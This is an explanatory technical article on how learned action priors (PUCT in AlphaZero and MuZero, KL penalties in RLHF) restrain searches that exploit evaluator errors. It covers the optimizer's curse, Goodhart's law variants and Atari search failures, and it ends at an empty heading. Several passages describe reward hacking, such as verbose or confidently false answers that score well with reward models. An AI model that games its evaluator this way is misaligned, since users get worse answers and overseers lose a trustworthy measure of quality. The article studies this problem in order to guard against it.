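# Learned action priors as a limit on search that exploits evaluator errors

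## Search, learned evaluators and action priors

A learned action prior is a probability distribution over the actions open to an AI system. Developers train it on data, often records of what people did, and use it to guide or restrain a search for high-scoring actions. In a chess program, the prior gives a probability to each legal move, and in a language model it gives one to each possible answer. Developers usually use a prior to save computation, because a search that starts from likely actions spends less time on poor ones. The prior may also make the search safer. The scores come from a learned function that contains errors, so a search for high scores can pick an action that scores well only because of an error. Keeping the search near the actions that people usually take may also keep it where the scores are right.

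### A chess position

A chess program faces a state (the position on the board) and chooses an action (a legal move). A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The true value is whatever the designers want to maximise. In chess it is the result of the game under perfect play, counted as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. No program can calculate this by checking every sequence of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives figures for chess of about 35 legal moves a turn and about 80 turns a game, or roughly 10^123 possible sequences. A program therefore relies on an evaluator, a learned function that estimates the true value from the state alone.

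In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) studied how AlphaZero's evaluator scores positions that chess players devised to trick computers. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In one position, White has only two legal moves, both with the king, and both lead to a draw. AlphaZero's policy gave the two moves roughly equal probability, which is harmless because either is correct, but its evaluator scored both as wins for White.

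AlphaZero runs a search instead of acting on that first estimate. Search here means any procedure that compares options by the evaluator's score and favours the high scorers. The program follows many lines of play from the current position, scores the position at the end of each line, and adds that score to the average for every move in the line. When choosing which move to explore next, it favours moves with a high average score, a high probability under the policy and a low visit count (the number of times the search has already tried that move from that position). The policy's probabilities are the prior. This term is unrelated to priors in Bayesian statistics, as a footnote in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) points out.

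In the position with two king moves, the search correctly lowered the evaluator's estimate from a win to a draw. In another position, the evaluator also estimated a win, but the search changed this to a loss, when correct play leads to a draw. Looking further ahead can therefore correct an evaluator's error or replace it with a different one.

### An answer from a language model

The same terms apply to language models, where the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the model is the policy. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, and the human judge prefers the second answer.

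The true value is the real quality of the answer, which nobody observes directly. The evaluator is a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a single number. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry assumption that people prefer an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)). Under this assumption, people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the scores differ by one point, and 95% of the time when they differ by three.

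A developer can search over answers by sampling several and keeping the one with the highest score. The other common method is reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a reward model trained on human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the resulting signal as "at best a proxy". An exploit is an option that the evaluator scores highly but whose true value is low. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists typical exploits such as long-winded answers that score well because they are long, and confident answers that are false. Over-optimization is the stage at which a higher evaluator score comes with a lower true value.

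### Priors from people and priors from search

AlphaGo, the Go program that Silver, Huang and colleagues built before AlphaZero, used an imitation prior, which is one trained to predict what people or another trusted demonstrator would do. They trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict strong players' moves, and it predicted 57% of the moves in games held out of training. They also used reinforcement learning to improve a second network, which won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. Yet the imitation network worked better inside the search. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

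A pretrained language model is also an imitation prior, because it is trained to predict the next piece of existing text. Imitating that text doesn't always produce what a user wants. Lambert gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then produced fragments of web pages, including an internet gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Developers therefore usually train the model further on good example answers before they begin RLHF. The resulting model typically serves as the base policy, the distribution that a method measures or limits departures from, which in RLHF is usually called the reference policy.

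Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaZero learned its prior without human games, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It began with random play, and training then moved its policy towards the move probabilities that its own searches produced and its evaluator towards the actual results of the games. A high prior probability in AlphaZero therefore means that earlier searches, which used earlier versions of the evaluator, favoured the move, whereas in AlphaGo it means that a strong human player would probably make the move. Both priors help a search find good moves quickly, but only AlphaGo's adds a judgement from outside the system.

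Either kind saves a lot of computation. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time, and lost none of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues attributed this to the network's ability to focus the search on the most promising lines.

### Where an evaluator is accurate

Training adjusts an evaluator to reduce its average error on the training examples. Errors on kinds of states that never appear in those examples don't affect this average, so training can reduce it without correcting them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says more generally that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on.

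AlphaZero's design could handle the trick chess positions once it had practised on similar ones. With a million simulations per position, AlphaZero at first solved 3.64% of the 53 puzzles. Zahavy and colleagues then started its practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, and it solved 96.23%. When they split the set at random, trained it on one part and tested it on the other, it solved 88.24% of the unseen puzzles. When they trained it on one Penrose position (a type of puzzle built to mislead engines) and tested it on another, the solve rate was 11.76%. These rates measure the whole program, including the prior and search, so they do not isolate the evaluator.

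*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) provides a more direct measurement for reward models. It tested how often a reward model for English summaries picked the summary that people preferred. The model was right 72.3% of the time on English text, 70.3% when only the prompts were translated into French, Spanish or German, 65.7% when only the answers were translated, and 64.4% when both were. Guessing would give 50%, so translating the answers alone removed about three tenths of the model's advantage over chance. The effect of changing the answers matters for search because search changes the answers and leaves the prompts alone. In a second test, which altered words at random, small alterations reduced the model's accuracy faster than its confidence. Translation and random word changes are crude substitutes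 for what a search would produce, but *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also reports that reward models can misjudge answers written in the style of a different language model, or answers to harder mathematics problems than those in their training data.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard RLHF procedure, in which people compare pairs of answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. The same model then serves as the base policy, so staying near the base policy means staying near the answers used to train the reward model.

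### Measuring the distance from a prior

The simplest measure of "near" is the density ratio, which is an option's probability after search divided by its probability under the base policy. Suppose the base policy chooses option A with probability 0.9 and option B with probability 0.1, and after search each has probability 0.5. The density ratio is then 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B.

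The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence condenses these ratios into one number. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken under the first of the two distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/Q(a)]

The result depends on the order of the arguments. With the search distribution first, the example gives 0.5 × ln 0.56 + 0.5 × ln 5 ≈ 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With the base policy first, it gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

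The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under the base policy. The ratio always averages 1 under that policy, so the variance in the example is 0.9 × (0.56 − 1)² + 0.1 × (5 − 1)² ≈ 1.78. The measures differ far more when search makes a very rare option common. The second column below shows the same calculation with B's probability at 0.001 under the base policy and still 0.5 after search.

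| | B starts at 0.1 | B starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of B | 5 | 500 |
| KL, search first | 0.51 nats | 2.76 nats |
| KL, base policy first | 0.37 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Chi-squared | 1.78 | 249 |

When the base policy comes first, the KL divergence for this change is small, and it would stay below 0.70 nats however rare B had been at the start. This order mainly penalises a search for abandoning options, and the divergence would be infinite if the search gave A no probability. The other order penalises a search for taking up options that the base policy rarely chooses. In practice, the usual RLHF penalty puts the new policy first, whereas *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that AlphaZero's search approximately solves an optimisation problem in which the prior comes first.

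Chi-squared reacts most strongly when a rare option becomes common. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) define it as half the variance and argue that it is a better warning than KL. They show that its size, unlike KL's, tracks how far the accuracy of a reward model trained on the base policy's answers carries over to a new policy.

### One exploit in ten thousand

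A small invented case shows what is at stake. A system can take three kinds of action:

| Kind of action | Prior probability | Evaluator's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.0999 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 5 | −100 |

A system that samples from the prior earns 0.0999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 100 = 0.0899 on average. This is usually safe but wasteful, because the system takes the good actions, worth 1 each, only about a tenth of the time. A system that always picks the action with the top score takes the exploit every time and earns −100.

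The evaluator in this case correctly scores 99.99% of the actions sampled from the prior. A developer who tested it on a thousand such actions would miss the exploit about nine times in ten. The error becomes serious only when a process such as search selects for high scores.

A limit on divergence from the prior could, in principle, permit a search that always takes good actions and forbid one that always takes the exploit. The first search would raise the probability of good actions about tenfold, giving a KL divergence from the prior of 2.3 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 9. The second would raise the exploit's probability ten thousandfold, giving a KL divergence of 9.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 9,999.

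*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) goes further and states that staying close to the base policy "ensures" that the reward model scores only familiar kinds of answer. That claim is too strong even for this invented case, in which the prior produces the exploit once in ten thousand draws. The case is favourable because the exploit is so rare and the evaluator is right about everything common. If people often used the exploit themselves, staying close to their behaviour would not keep the search away from it.

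PUCT priors in game engines, KL penalties in language-model training, best-of-n sampling, and quantilizers all keep a search near a prior, but in different ways. Priors are known to save computation. It is less clear whether they also keep a search away from states that the evaluator misjudges, and how far anyone can rely on them to do so when the exploits are unknown.

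## How search magnifies an evaluator's errors

Search magnifies an evaluator's errors in two ways. It favours options that the evaluator happens to overrate, even when the errors average zero across all options. It also leads to states unlike those in the training data, and the errors in these states are larger or biased in one direction.

### The highest of many noisy scores

Suppose a search compares three options that all have a true value of 0. The evaluator's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because the search picks the option with the highest error. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples and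 gives a short proof that the effect is general.

Let A be the option with the highest score and B the option with the highest true value. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most as high as B's, so the evaluator overstates A by at least as much as it overstates B. The errors don't affect which option is B, so the overstatement of B averages zero, and the overstatement of A averages zero or more. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution and whether or not the errors are independent.

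The size of the effect does depend on the shape. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, the chance that one error exceeds a level x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2σ²), so among n options about n·e^(−x²/2σ²) errors exceed x. The highest error lies near the level at which this number equals 1:

n·e^(−x²/2σ²) = 1, which gives x = σ√(2 ln n)

The formula runs a little high because it uses a rough estimate of the tail.

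| Options compared | σ√(2 ln n) | Exact average of the highest error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15σ | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 3.03σ | 2.51σ |
| 10,000 | 4.29σ | 3.85σ |

Searching 10,000 options instead of 100 adds only 1.34σ to the overstatement, because large normal errors are very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that long-tailed errors can make optimisation harmful.

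The overstatement shrinks when the options differ in true value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, they put the average overstatement at 0.22σ, but that number came from a faulty simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised it to 0.54σ. The search picks the best of these options 73% of the time. At a spacing of two standard deviations, it picks the best option 92% of the time, and the overstatement is 0.21σ.

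The effect is also smaller when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and the evaluator is equally likely to score each one too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option is scored too high 75% of the time, and the search picks such an option. If the errors always match, the winning score is too high only half the time and is right on average.

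An inflated score does no damage if the search still picks a good option. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of inflation regressional Goodhart. They describe it as the simplest of four versions of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, and as unavoidable with any inexact measure. They model the score as the true value plus normal noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the true values are also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, an option that scores s above average has an expected true advantage of s·τ²/(τ² + σ²). When τ and σ are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real on average. Selecting for higher scores still raises the expected true value, but by less than the scores rise.

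*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same relation for loops that keep a proposed change if it measures better than the current version. Such loops can also keep harmful changes. If a change's true effect is a loss of e and the measurement noise has standard deviation e, the loop keeps the change about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is higher than the true effect by 1.53e on average, so a loss of e looks like a gain of about 0.5e.

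Smith and Winkler propose correcting each score with a Bayesian prior, which is a belief about the true values formed before scoring, and choosing by the corrected scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest version to beat because this correction exists, although Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. If every score is equally noisy and the options look alike beforehand, the correction shrinks all scores in proportion and leaves their order unchanged. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others, because an uncorrected search favours the noisy ones.

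### States unlike the training data

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for cases in which selection pushes a system into a region where the relationship between score and true value no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose an action of size x has a true value of x − 0.1x², and every training example has x between 0 and 1. An evaluator that scores the action as x is off by at most 0.1 on these examples. A search over sizes up to 20 will choose x = 20, which scores 20 but has a true value of −20. The best action is x = 5, with a true value of 2.5. A search confined to the training range would choose x = 1, with a true value of 0.9, which is much lower than the best but far better than −20.

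The relationship itself can also change. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. No number of readings from calmer days would show the fault.

Neither example depends on luck, so a correction based on the size of past errors would not help. An ordinary test on fresh data may not help either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model of a treatment's effect is accurate, stable and calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and the analysts choose a treatment using one dataset and evaluate it using another. Optimisation still selects a treatment from a region with little data, where the predicted benefit can be arbitrarily large even though the real benefit is zero. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs avoid extremal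 Goodhart. This is the basic argument for keeping a search near a base policy.

### Atari agents that played worse with search

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, found both larger errors and selection for them in game-playing agents. They took published Rainbow agents, neural networks that had trained on 50 million frames of Atari video games and reached superhuman scores. A Rainbow agent has an evaluator that estimates, for each action, the total future points it will lead to, and it normally plays the action with the highest estimate. Hallak and colleagues added a tree search without retraining anything. The search tried every sequence of d actions and gave each sequence the total

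r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(d−1)·r_(d−1) + γ^d·Q

where the r terms are the points earned at each step, Q is the evaluator's estimate at the end, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later points count for less. It then played the first action of the best sequence. The points and future states came from an exact emulator of the games, so the search had no errors except the evaluator's.

This search would play perfectly with unlimited depth, but at the depths tested it often lowered the agents' scores, sometimes to the level of random play. Searching a single step ahead lowered scores the most, and the drop was larger in Frostbite than in any other game.

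In one position from Breakout, for example, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air, the ball was falling and the correct move was left. The evaluator ranked left first among the four possible moves from the current state. But when the search looked one step ahead, the evaluator gave the state reached by moving left the lowest value of the four resulting states. That low value was reasonable, because the agent was about to lose. The trained agent had rarely visited the other three states, and the evaluator overrated them, so the search chose to move right.

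Hallak and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring the Bellman error, the gap between the evaluator's estimate for an action and the estimate one step later, when the points earned and the next state are known. Over 200 episodes, the average error for actions the agent would not have chosen was 1.5 times the error for its own choices in Breakout and twice as large in Frostbite. The agent and the one-step search chose the same action in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. The search was therefore biased against the agent's own choice, since picking at random would have matched it more often, about 25% of the time with Breakout's four actions and 5.6% with Frostbite's 18.

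Their explanation for this bias extends the optimizer's curse to options with unequal noise. They assume that the estimates at the end of each sequence have normal errors averaging zero, with standard deviation σₒ if the sequence starts with the agent's own action and a larger σₑ if it starts with any other. With A actions and a depth of d, A^(d−1) sequences start with the agent's action and A^d − A^(d−1) start with the others. At depth one, the agent's action has a single estimate, which is right on average, and search compares it with the highest of A − 1 noisier estimates. If the other actions are equally good, the highest of their estimates is too high by an average of 0.85σₑ in Breakout, which has three other actions, and about 1.79σₑ in Frostbite, which has 17.

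At greater depths both groups contain many sequences, and each maximum is too high. Hallak and colleagues approximate the overstatement among n estimates as σ(√(2 ln n) − 0.5), which corrects most of the excess in the simpler formula. Setting n to roughly A^d for the other actions and A^(d−1) for the agent's own gives the unfair advantage of the other actions:

γ^d·[√(2 ln A)·(σₑ√d − σₒ√(d−1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2]

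The part in square brackets grows with depth, but the factor γ^d eventually shrinks the whole expression. Hallak and colleagues use this to explain why deeper searches did less damage, since a deeper search relies more on points actually earned and less on the evaluator.

The correction subtracts this quantity from the score of every action except the agent's own. The search then departs from the agent's policy only when the apparent gain exceeds what noise would produce. The agent's policy thus serves as a simple base policy, with a fixed penalty for leaving it. The method estimates σₒ and σₑ from the Bellman errors one step into the tree. With the penalty, search improved on the original agents even at depth one, and the improvement grew with depth. At depth four, scores more than doubled, and in BeamRider they rose about fivefold. The exception was Asteroids, where plain search already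 worked as well as the corrected version.

These gains do not show that the noise model is right. The model assumes errors that average zero, but the Breakout example involves systematic overrating. Hallak and colleagues tuned a constant that multiplies the penalty, and a larger penalty could have compensated for both kinds of error. The Bellman error is also an imperfect measure, since it is small whenever two successive estimates are wrong by the same amount.

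Hallak and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training new agents with search from the start, so the evaluator learned from the states that the search visited. These agents used no penalty, and they generally scored higher with deeper search. After two days of training, the average score in Space Invaders was 675 with one-step search and 2,550 with four-step search.

### Averaging scores or taking the best

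Searches differ in how they combine scores. Stockfish and most earlier chess programs use minimax, which values a position by its best continuation when it is the program's turn and by its worst when it is the opponent's. AlphaZero averages the scores of all the positions it has examined below a move. Silver and colleagues argued that any spurious errors a neural network makes tend to cancel in an average, whereas minimax carries the biggest ones to the root of the tree, which is the current position. AlphaZero's wins over Stockfish do not test this argument, because the two programs also had different evaluators.

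The argument works well for independent errors and a single layer of choice. The average of 100 scores has an error with standard deviation 0.1σ, whereas the highest of them is too high by 2.51σ on average. Minimax is less vulnerable than this comparison suggests, because the opponent chooses replies with low scores. Suppose the program has ten moves, the opponent has ten replies to each, and all 100 resulting positions have a true value of 0. The lowest score among ten replies averages −1.54σ. The program then takes the highest of ten such minimums, which has a median of −0.72σ. The largest overestimates rarely reach the root because the opponent nearly always has another reply with a lower score.

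Averaging cancels only errors that differ from one position to the next. Positions below the same move share most of their pieces, so if the evaluator misjudges a feature in one, it is likely to misjudge it in many. If a quarter of the error variance is common to the whole subtree, the error of an average over N positions has standard deviation σ√(0.25 + 0.75/N), where σ is the standard deviation for a single position. This is 0.51σ for 100 positions and 0.50σ for 10,000, so further search hardly reduces the error. The shared error can make the wrong move look best unless it is the same for every move.

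AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, partly guarded against evaluator errors by randomly rotating or reflecting each board before scoring it, so that its averages covered different biases. Chess lacks these symmetries, and AlphaZero dropped the step for all its games. A line of play that the evaluator overrates also attracts more visits, and each visit adds another score to AlphaZero's average, so the lines that look best come to dominate it.

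Averaging can also introduce new errors. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied UCT, a standard averaging search that has no action prior. Researchers in the 1980s had found artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, and later work showed that the problem disappears if neighbouring positions have sufficiently similar true values. Nguyen and Ramanujan built games in which every position is a win or a loss and a player in a winning position always has at least one move that preserves the win. Each of the player's other moves gives up the win with a set probability, called the critical rate.

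In games where every move but the best one loses, UCT can provably decide worse with more search, even if its evaluator is perfect. Deep in the tree, the proportion of winning positions becomes nearly the same below a good move and a bad one, so averages no longer distinguish them. The proof requires an extremely strong preference for rarely tried moves. With a budget of 100 positions, UCT's exploration constant would have to be at least about 330, which spreads the search almost evenly. The same decline nevertheless appeared in experiments on a range of these games. Chess has similarly unforgiving positions. In 40–50% of sampled positions, more than nine tenths of the alternatives to the best move changed the expected winner, according to Stockfish.

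### Evaluator errors in solved games

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) measured how much error an averaging search can hide in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four, where the correct result of a position can be computed. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero learned to play optimally with search, but its evaluator still gave badly wrong values to some legal positions, including confident predictions of a loss where the player could force a win. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In many of these positions, the policy favoured the winning move while the evaluator predicted defeat, a conflict that AlphaZero's training does not penalise.

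For the two larger games, Grupen and colleagues made a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move that its search rated least likely. They collected the endgame positions with a squared error above 1, out of a maximum of 4. There were 10,241 such positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, with an average error of 2.63, and 52,768 in Connect Four, with an average of 2.36. These averages don't measure typical accuracy, because they cover only positions selected for large errors. Three separately trained networks all made large errors on the 4×4 positions, so the errors come more from the training method than from chance, and averaging the networks would not remove them.

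Grupen and colleagues reduced the errors by changing the training. Their version sometimes chose moves by the evaluator's scores alone, which exposed conflicts between the evaluator and the policy. It also trained on rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copies of positions, picking the copy whose value differed most from the original's. The average error on the collected positions fell to 1.20 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 1.29 in Connect Four. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) also reports that the retrained policy was much better than AlphaZero's when both played without search. It attributes this to less reliance on averaging over many simulations.

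That result is consistent with Silver and colleagues' claim that averaging removes some errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Tic-tac-toe games last at most nine moves, so even a search of 25 simulations often reaches finished games, where the rules determine the exact result. Search could therefore have corrected the evaluator by replacing its estimates with true results. In chess or Go, a search usually stops long before the end of the game and has to rely on the evaluator's scores. The action prior then partly determines which scores enter the average. Researchers have examined its effect by removing it from MuZero, AlphaZero's successor.

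## The PUCT prior in game engines

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero choose which move to explore using a rule called PUCT (predictor plus upper confidence bound, applied to trees). Under this rule, the prior largely determines how soon the search first explores an unlikely move. After that, the prior does little to stop the search from returning to the move if it scores well.

### The selection rule

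At each position in its tree, the program gives every legal move the score

Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n)

and follows the move with the highest score. Q is the average of the evaluator's scores for the positions examined so far below the move, P is the move's prior probability, n is its visit count, N is the total visit count of all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for exploration. A visit to one move shrinks that move's bonus and slightly raises the bonus of every other move.

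In an invented position with three moves, move A has a prior of 0.70, B has 0.25 and C has 0.05. For simplicity, every visit to A returns a score of 0.1, every visit to B 0.3 and every visit to C 0.9. C is an exploit with a true value of −1. Unvisited moves start with a value of 0, and the exploration constant c is 1.25.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
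| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (highest prior breaks the tie) |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.313 | 0.063 | A |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.442 | 0.088 | A |
| 4 | 0.479 | 0.541 | 0.108 | B |
| 5 | 0.538 | 0.613 | 0.125 | B |
| 6 | 0.589 | 0.533 | 0.140 | A |
| 40 | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.390 | C |

For the first 39 simulations, the search alternates between A and B while C's bonus slowly grows. On the 40th it tries C, and C's score jumps to about 1.1. The remaining simulations up to the 100th all go to C, which ends with 61 visits, compared with 21 for B and 18 for A. A program that plays its most visited move would choose B after 50 simulations but C, the exploit, after 100.

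PUCT descends from UCB1, a rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. UCB1 uses a bonus of c·√(ln N/(1 + n)) and has mathematical guarantees. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describes PUCT as the standard choice today, but adds that researchers generally believe its designers found the formula by experiment. The designers added the prior, dropped the logarithm and moved 1 + n outside the square root. These changes greatly affect how long the search takes to try an unlikely move.

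### How long an unlikely move waits

An unvisited move has no average score, so the program has to assign it a starting value. Its total score is then the starting value plus c·P·√N. The leading move has many visits and therefore a small bonus, so its total score is close to its average. Call the difference between that average and the starting value the gap. The search first tries the unvisited move when c·P·√N reaches the gap:

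√N ≈ gap/(c·P), or N ≈ (gap/(c·P))²

Suppose c is 1.25, unvisited moves start with a value of 0 (a draw) and the leading move averages 0.3. The search then first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 24² ≈ 580 simulations, and a move with a prior of 0.0001 after about 2,400² ≈ 5.8 million. The number of simulations is inversely proportional to the square of the prior, so a prior a hundred times smaller requires ten thousand times as many. At 80 thousand positions a second, AlphaZero would need about 72 seconds to reach the move with the lower prior.

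The starting value of an unvisited move matters as much as its prior. AlphaZero sets this value to 0, according to *Alphazero Primer*, from the documentation of Lc0, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. *What the FPU?* (2024), a blog post about a program that plays five in a row, explains that when a player is losing, the moves already tried average below 0, so untried moves look better than all of them, however low their priors. The next table shows the waits for three gaps. It includes the leading move's own bonus and assumes that this move has nearly all the prior probability and visits.

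| Average of the leading move, with a starting value of 0 | Wait at prior 0.01 | Wait at prior 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (losing) | 13 | 17 |
| 0 (even) | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.3 (winning) | 760 | 5.8 million |

A losing program therefore gets almost no protection from its prior. Lc0 avoids this by starting unvisited moves a fixed amount below the average value of the current position, so the delay before a move is first tried doesn't depend on who is winning. The experiments in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* started unvisited moves at the lowest value found anywhere in the tree, after rescaling all values to lie between 0 and 1. If the leading move is near the top of that range, the gap between it and an unvisited move is close to 1, and a move with a prior of 0.0001 is first tried after about 64 million simulations.

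The constant can also change during a search. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) gives MuZero's version as 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653)/19,652), which stays near 1.25 for the first few thousand simulations and then climbs. With a gap of 0.3, this increase cuts the wait for a move with a prior of 0.0001 from 5.8 million simulations to about 460,000.

A version of PUCT that kept UCB1's logarithm would delay the rarest moves far longer. Its bonus is c·√(P·ln N/(1 + n)), so the search doesn't try an unvisited move until ln N reaches gap²/(c²·P). With a gap of 0.3, a move with a prior of 0.01 is first tried after about 320 simulations, somewhat sooner than under PUCT, but a move with a prior of 0.0001 is first tried after about 10^250, more than any computer could ever run. PUCT was designed for strong play, and it happens to try the rarest moves much sooner.

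All these waits are measured in simulations, so more computing power weakens the restraint. With a gap of 0.3 and a constant c of 1.25, one second of search at AlphaZero's speed reaches moves with priors down to about 0.00085, and 100 seconds reaches priors ten times smaller. Waits are longer for moves deeper in the tree, because N counts only visits to the position where the move is available. If one simulation in a hundred passes through a position, a wait of 580 visits there takes 58,000 simulations from the root.

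### What the visit counts maximise

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that PUCT also has an exact mathematical interpretation. Let q be the list of average scores, one for each move, and let y be any probability distribution over the moves. As a search proceeds, the share of visits that each move receives tracks the distribution y that maximises

q·y − λ·KL(prior, y), where λ = c·√N/(|A| + N)

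and |A| is the number of legal moves. The first term is the average score of a player who chooses moves according to y, and the second is a penalty for departing from the prior. The proof shows that each simulation goes to the move for which one extra visit would raise this quantity fastest. If the scores and λ stopped changing, no move's share of visits (with one extra visit counted for every move) would differ from its share in the ideal distribution by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). For 35 moves this limit is 0.25 after 100 simulations and 0.0034 after 10,000.

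The search's objective contains the evaluator's scores, not true values. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) point out in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* that improving this objective does not guarantee an improvement in true value. Any protection against evaluator errors has to come from the penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty's weight λ shrinks roughly as c/√N, where N is the number of simulations. Frankston and Howard (2026) give the weight as c/√N in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*. This formula is accurate for long searches but too high for short ones. With 35 moves and 100 simulations, it gives 0.125, while the exact weight is 0.093.

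The KL penalty also has the prior as its first argument, so it is small when search adopts a move with a low prior. Moving half the probability to a move with a prior of 0.0001, and scaling the other moves down equally, gives a penalty of only 0.69 nats, compared with 3.9 if the search distribution came first. Cutting a move's probability from 0.5 to 0.0001 reverses these values, giving 3.9 nats with the prior first and 0.69 with the search distribution first. The penalty therefore strongly discourages PUCT from dropping moves that the prior favours, but does little to stop it from adopting new ones. Frankston and Howard illustrate the first effect with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one winning 60% of the time and the other 40%. Starting from equal priors, PUCT never abandons the worse machine, whose share of the plays falls only in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of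 plays.

The formula for the best distribution shows that the prior resists an exploit only weakly. A move with prior P and score q gets a share of λ·P/(α − q), where α is above the highest score and makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose a position has 34 ordinary moves that score 0.3 and one exploit that scores 0.6 and has a prior of 0.0001. If the search already had the exploit's score, the best distribution would give the exploit the shares in the third column below. The last column uses the same weight λ but swaps the two distributions in the penalty, which makes each share proportional to P·e^(q/λ).

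| Simulations | λ (35 moves, c = 1.25) | Exploit's share, prior first | Exploit's share, search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.093 | 69% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00125 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

After 100 simulations, the exploit would still get only a quarter of one percent of the visits under the reversed penalty, but it would already get most of them under PUCT's. After 10,000, the weight is so small that neither order of the penalty helps. In a real search, the exploit's score is missing until the first visit, so PUCT restrains the search mostly by delaying that visit. With a starting value of 0, it comes after about 5.8 million simulations.

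A second, shorter delay follows the first visit, because the new move has to overtake moves that already have many visits. In the three-move example, C has one of 40 visits after the search discovers it and needs 21 more to take the lead. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* treats this lag as a defect and proposes using the best distribution directly, which would give C a 77% share right after its first visit. Removing the lag helps if C's high score is right but does harm if the score is an error.

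The proposal clearly beat standard MuZero in the Atari game Ms Pacman with five simulations per move, and the two became comparable at about 24 simulations. Most of the gain at five simulations came from using the best distribution as a training target for the prior. Choosing actual moves from it added little, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether it is safe to act immediately on a newly found high score.

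### MuZero with and without its prior

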